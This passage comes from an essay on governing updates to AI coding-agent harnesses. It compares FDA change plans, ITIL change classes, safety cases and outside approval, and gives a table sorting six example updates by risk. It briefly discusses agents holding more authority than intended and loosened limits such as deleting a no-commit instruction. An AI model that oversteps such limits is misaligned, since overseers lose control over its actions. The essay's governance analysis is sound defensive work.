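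The plans are also largely untested on anything resembling an agent. As of June 2026, FDA had apparently not authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of even simpler AI devices don't use the plans. FDA has begun to consider generative devices in a 2026 discussion paper, which suggests that makers might rerun benchmarks after a change. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA hasn't said what evidence a maker needs when an AI judge selected the change. Harness makers that let models grade their updates would face the same question, and they have no equivalent of FDA to approve a plan.

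### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many IT departments sort changes into three classes, following ITIL, a widely used set of practices. A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as setting up a new employee's account, and staff can make it without further approval if they follow a written procedure. A normal change needs its own risk assessment and approval from someone authorized to give it. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, gets a faster assessment, and staff may complete the paperwork afterwards.

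This system suits weekly releases better than FDA's plans do, because it needs no regulator and can handle unforeseen changes. But the standard class relies on the same procedure producing the same result each time. An edit to a system prompt may look like earlier harmless ones and still make the agent worse, or work well with one model and badly with another. CrowdStrike's earlier successful content updates gave it similar false confidence.

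IT departments also mostly use these classes for their own organisation's systems, so the people a bad change would hurt can take part in approving it. Users of a harness have no say in the maker's decision. An outage is also usually obvious within minutes, whereas an agent with too much authority may work for months without visible trouble.

### Four possible designs

The most thorough option is to extend model review to the whole system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an update in the configuration users will run, including its retained memory, tool policies and workflows. This would cover changes that a company might otherwise dismiss as settings. But a full assessment takes too long to repeat for every weekly release, so a company would probably do one every few months and release the updates in between without one.

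A safety case could cover some of that gap. The company would write down the conditions that make the agent safe enough, such as "the agent cannot reach the network without approval", and would review the safety case again whenever an update broke one. Checking an update against this list takes little work, but the check fails when engineers don't realise they have broken a condition, as could easily have happened with Anthropic's caching bug. OpenAI also admits it is difficult to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

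Sorting updates into classes lets reviewers focus on the riskiest ones, but someone has to pick the class before knowing what the update will do. A shorter system prompt might not need human approval under the criteria of Fu and colleagues. Yet deleting an instruction never to commit without being asked loosens a limit on the agent's behaviour, much as editing a permission rule would. The classification should therefore treat prompt lines that restrict the agent as permissions.

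Outside approval would take the decision away from a company that wants to ship, but it would require a body with enough staff to examine hundreds of releases. Akhtyamov points out that even in banking, where supervision is strict, the April 2026 US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. A company could instead give several of its own managers a veto. OpenAI's guidelines propose this for training runs, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. Internal vetoes are quicker to arrange than outside approval, but the managers still work for the company that wants to ship.

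Sorting updates into classes and requiring a short safety case seems the best fit for most harnesses. The class determines which checks an update gets, and the safety case's list of conditions gives the company a second chance to notice an update in the wrong class. A review of the whole system every few months could catch small changes that add up. Outside approval makes more sense for the update process than for each release, and mainly for agents that make medical or financial decisions.

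### Sorting six updates

The classification below is illustrative, and no law or standard prescribes it. It keeps the three classes from IT and adds a high-risk class for updates that give the agent more authority or make its mistakes harder to undo.

| Update | Illustrative class | Checks | Notice | Rollback plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo fix in a menu | Standard | Automated code tests; confirm that the model never reads the text | Changelog | Return to the previous version |
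| New tool that reads a team's issue tracker | Normal | Code tests in every permission mode; prompt injection tests; a set of ordinary tasks | Release notes, with advance warning for administrators | Turn the tool off from the server and cancel its access keys |
| Shorter system prompt | Normal | Paired runs with each supported model, including subagents; a test for every limit removed | Changelog showing the old and new text | Restore the old text |
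| Looser permission default | High-risk | Rates of missed dangers and needless blocks, including on vague requests; updated safety case; staged rollout | In the product before the first affected session; weeks of warning for administrators | Restore the old default for users who never chose a setting; look for harm done in the meantime |
| Automatic pushing | High-risk | Tests of branch limits, hooks and password scanning; updated safety case; staged rollout | A dialog before the first push | Turn it off; cancel exposed passwords and warn affected teams |
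| Urgent security patch | Emergency | Test of the flaw and all deny rules; a second engineer's approval; a few hours at limited scale; full review within a week | Advisory naming the affected versions, as soon as the fix is available | Disable the affected feature or ship another fix, because the old version still has the flaw |

Small details can move an update into another class. A typo fix in a tool description needs at least a short behavioural test, because the model reads the description. A tool that can also write to the issue tracker belongs in the high-risk class if its changes would be hard to reverse. A maker could ship automatic pushing as an option that is off by default, so that a fault would affect only people who had turned it on. But the pushes would be just as hard to undo, so the tests and the dialog would still be necessary.

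Engineers would probably object most to the checks on the shorter prompt. The new prompt adds no authority and may save users money, and paired runs with several models could cost more than writing the change. If the deleted lines only concern tone, a smaller test may be enough. But a maker that skips the test because the edit looks trivial relies on the same intuition that was wrong about Claude Code's two sentences on reply length.

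Most releases contain several changes, and the whole release should follow the rules for the strictest class among them. Otherwise a looser default could ship labeled as a security patch and get only a few hours of limited use. The maker should ship the patch alone and hold the new default for its own review.
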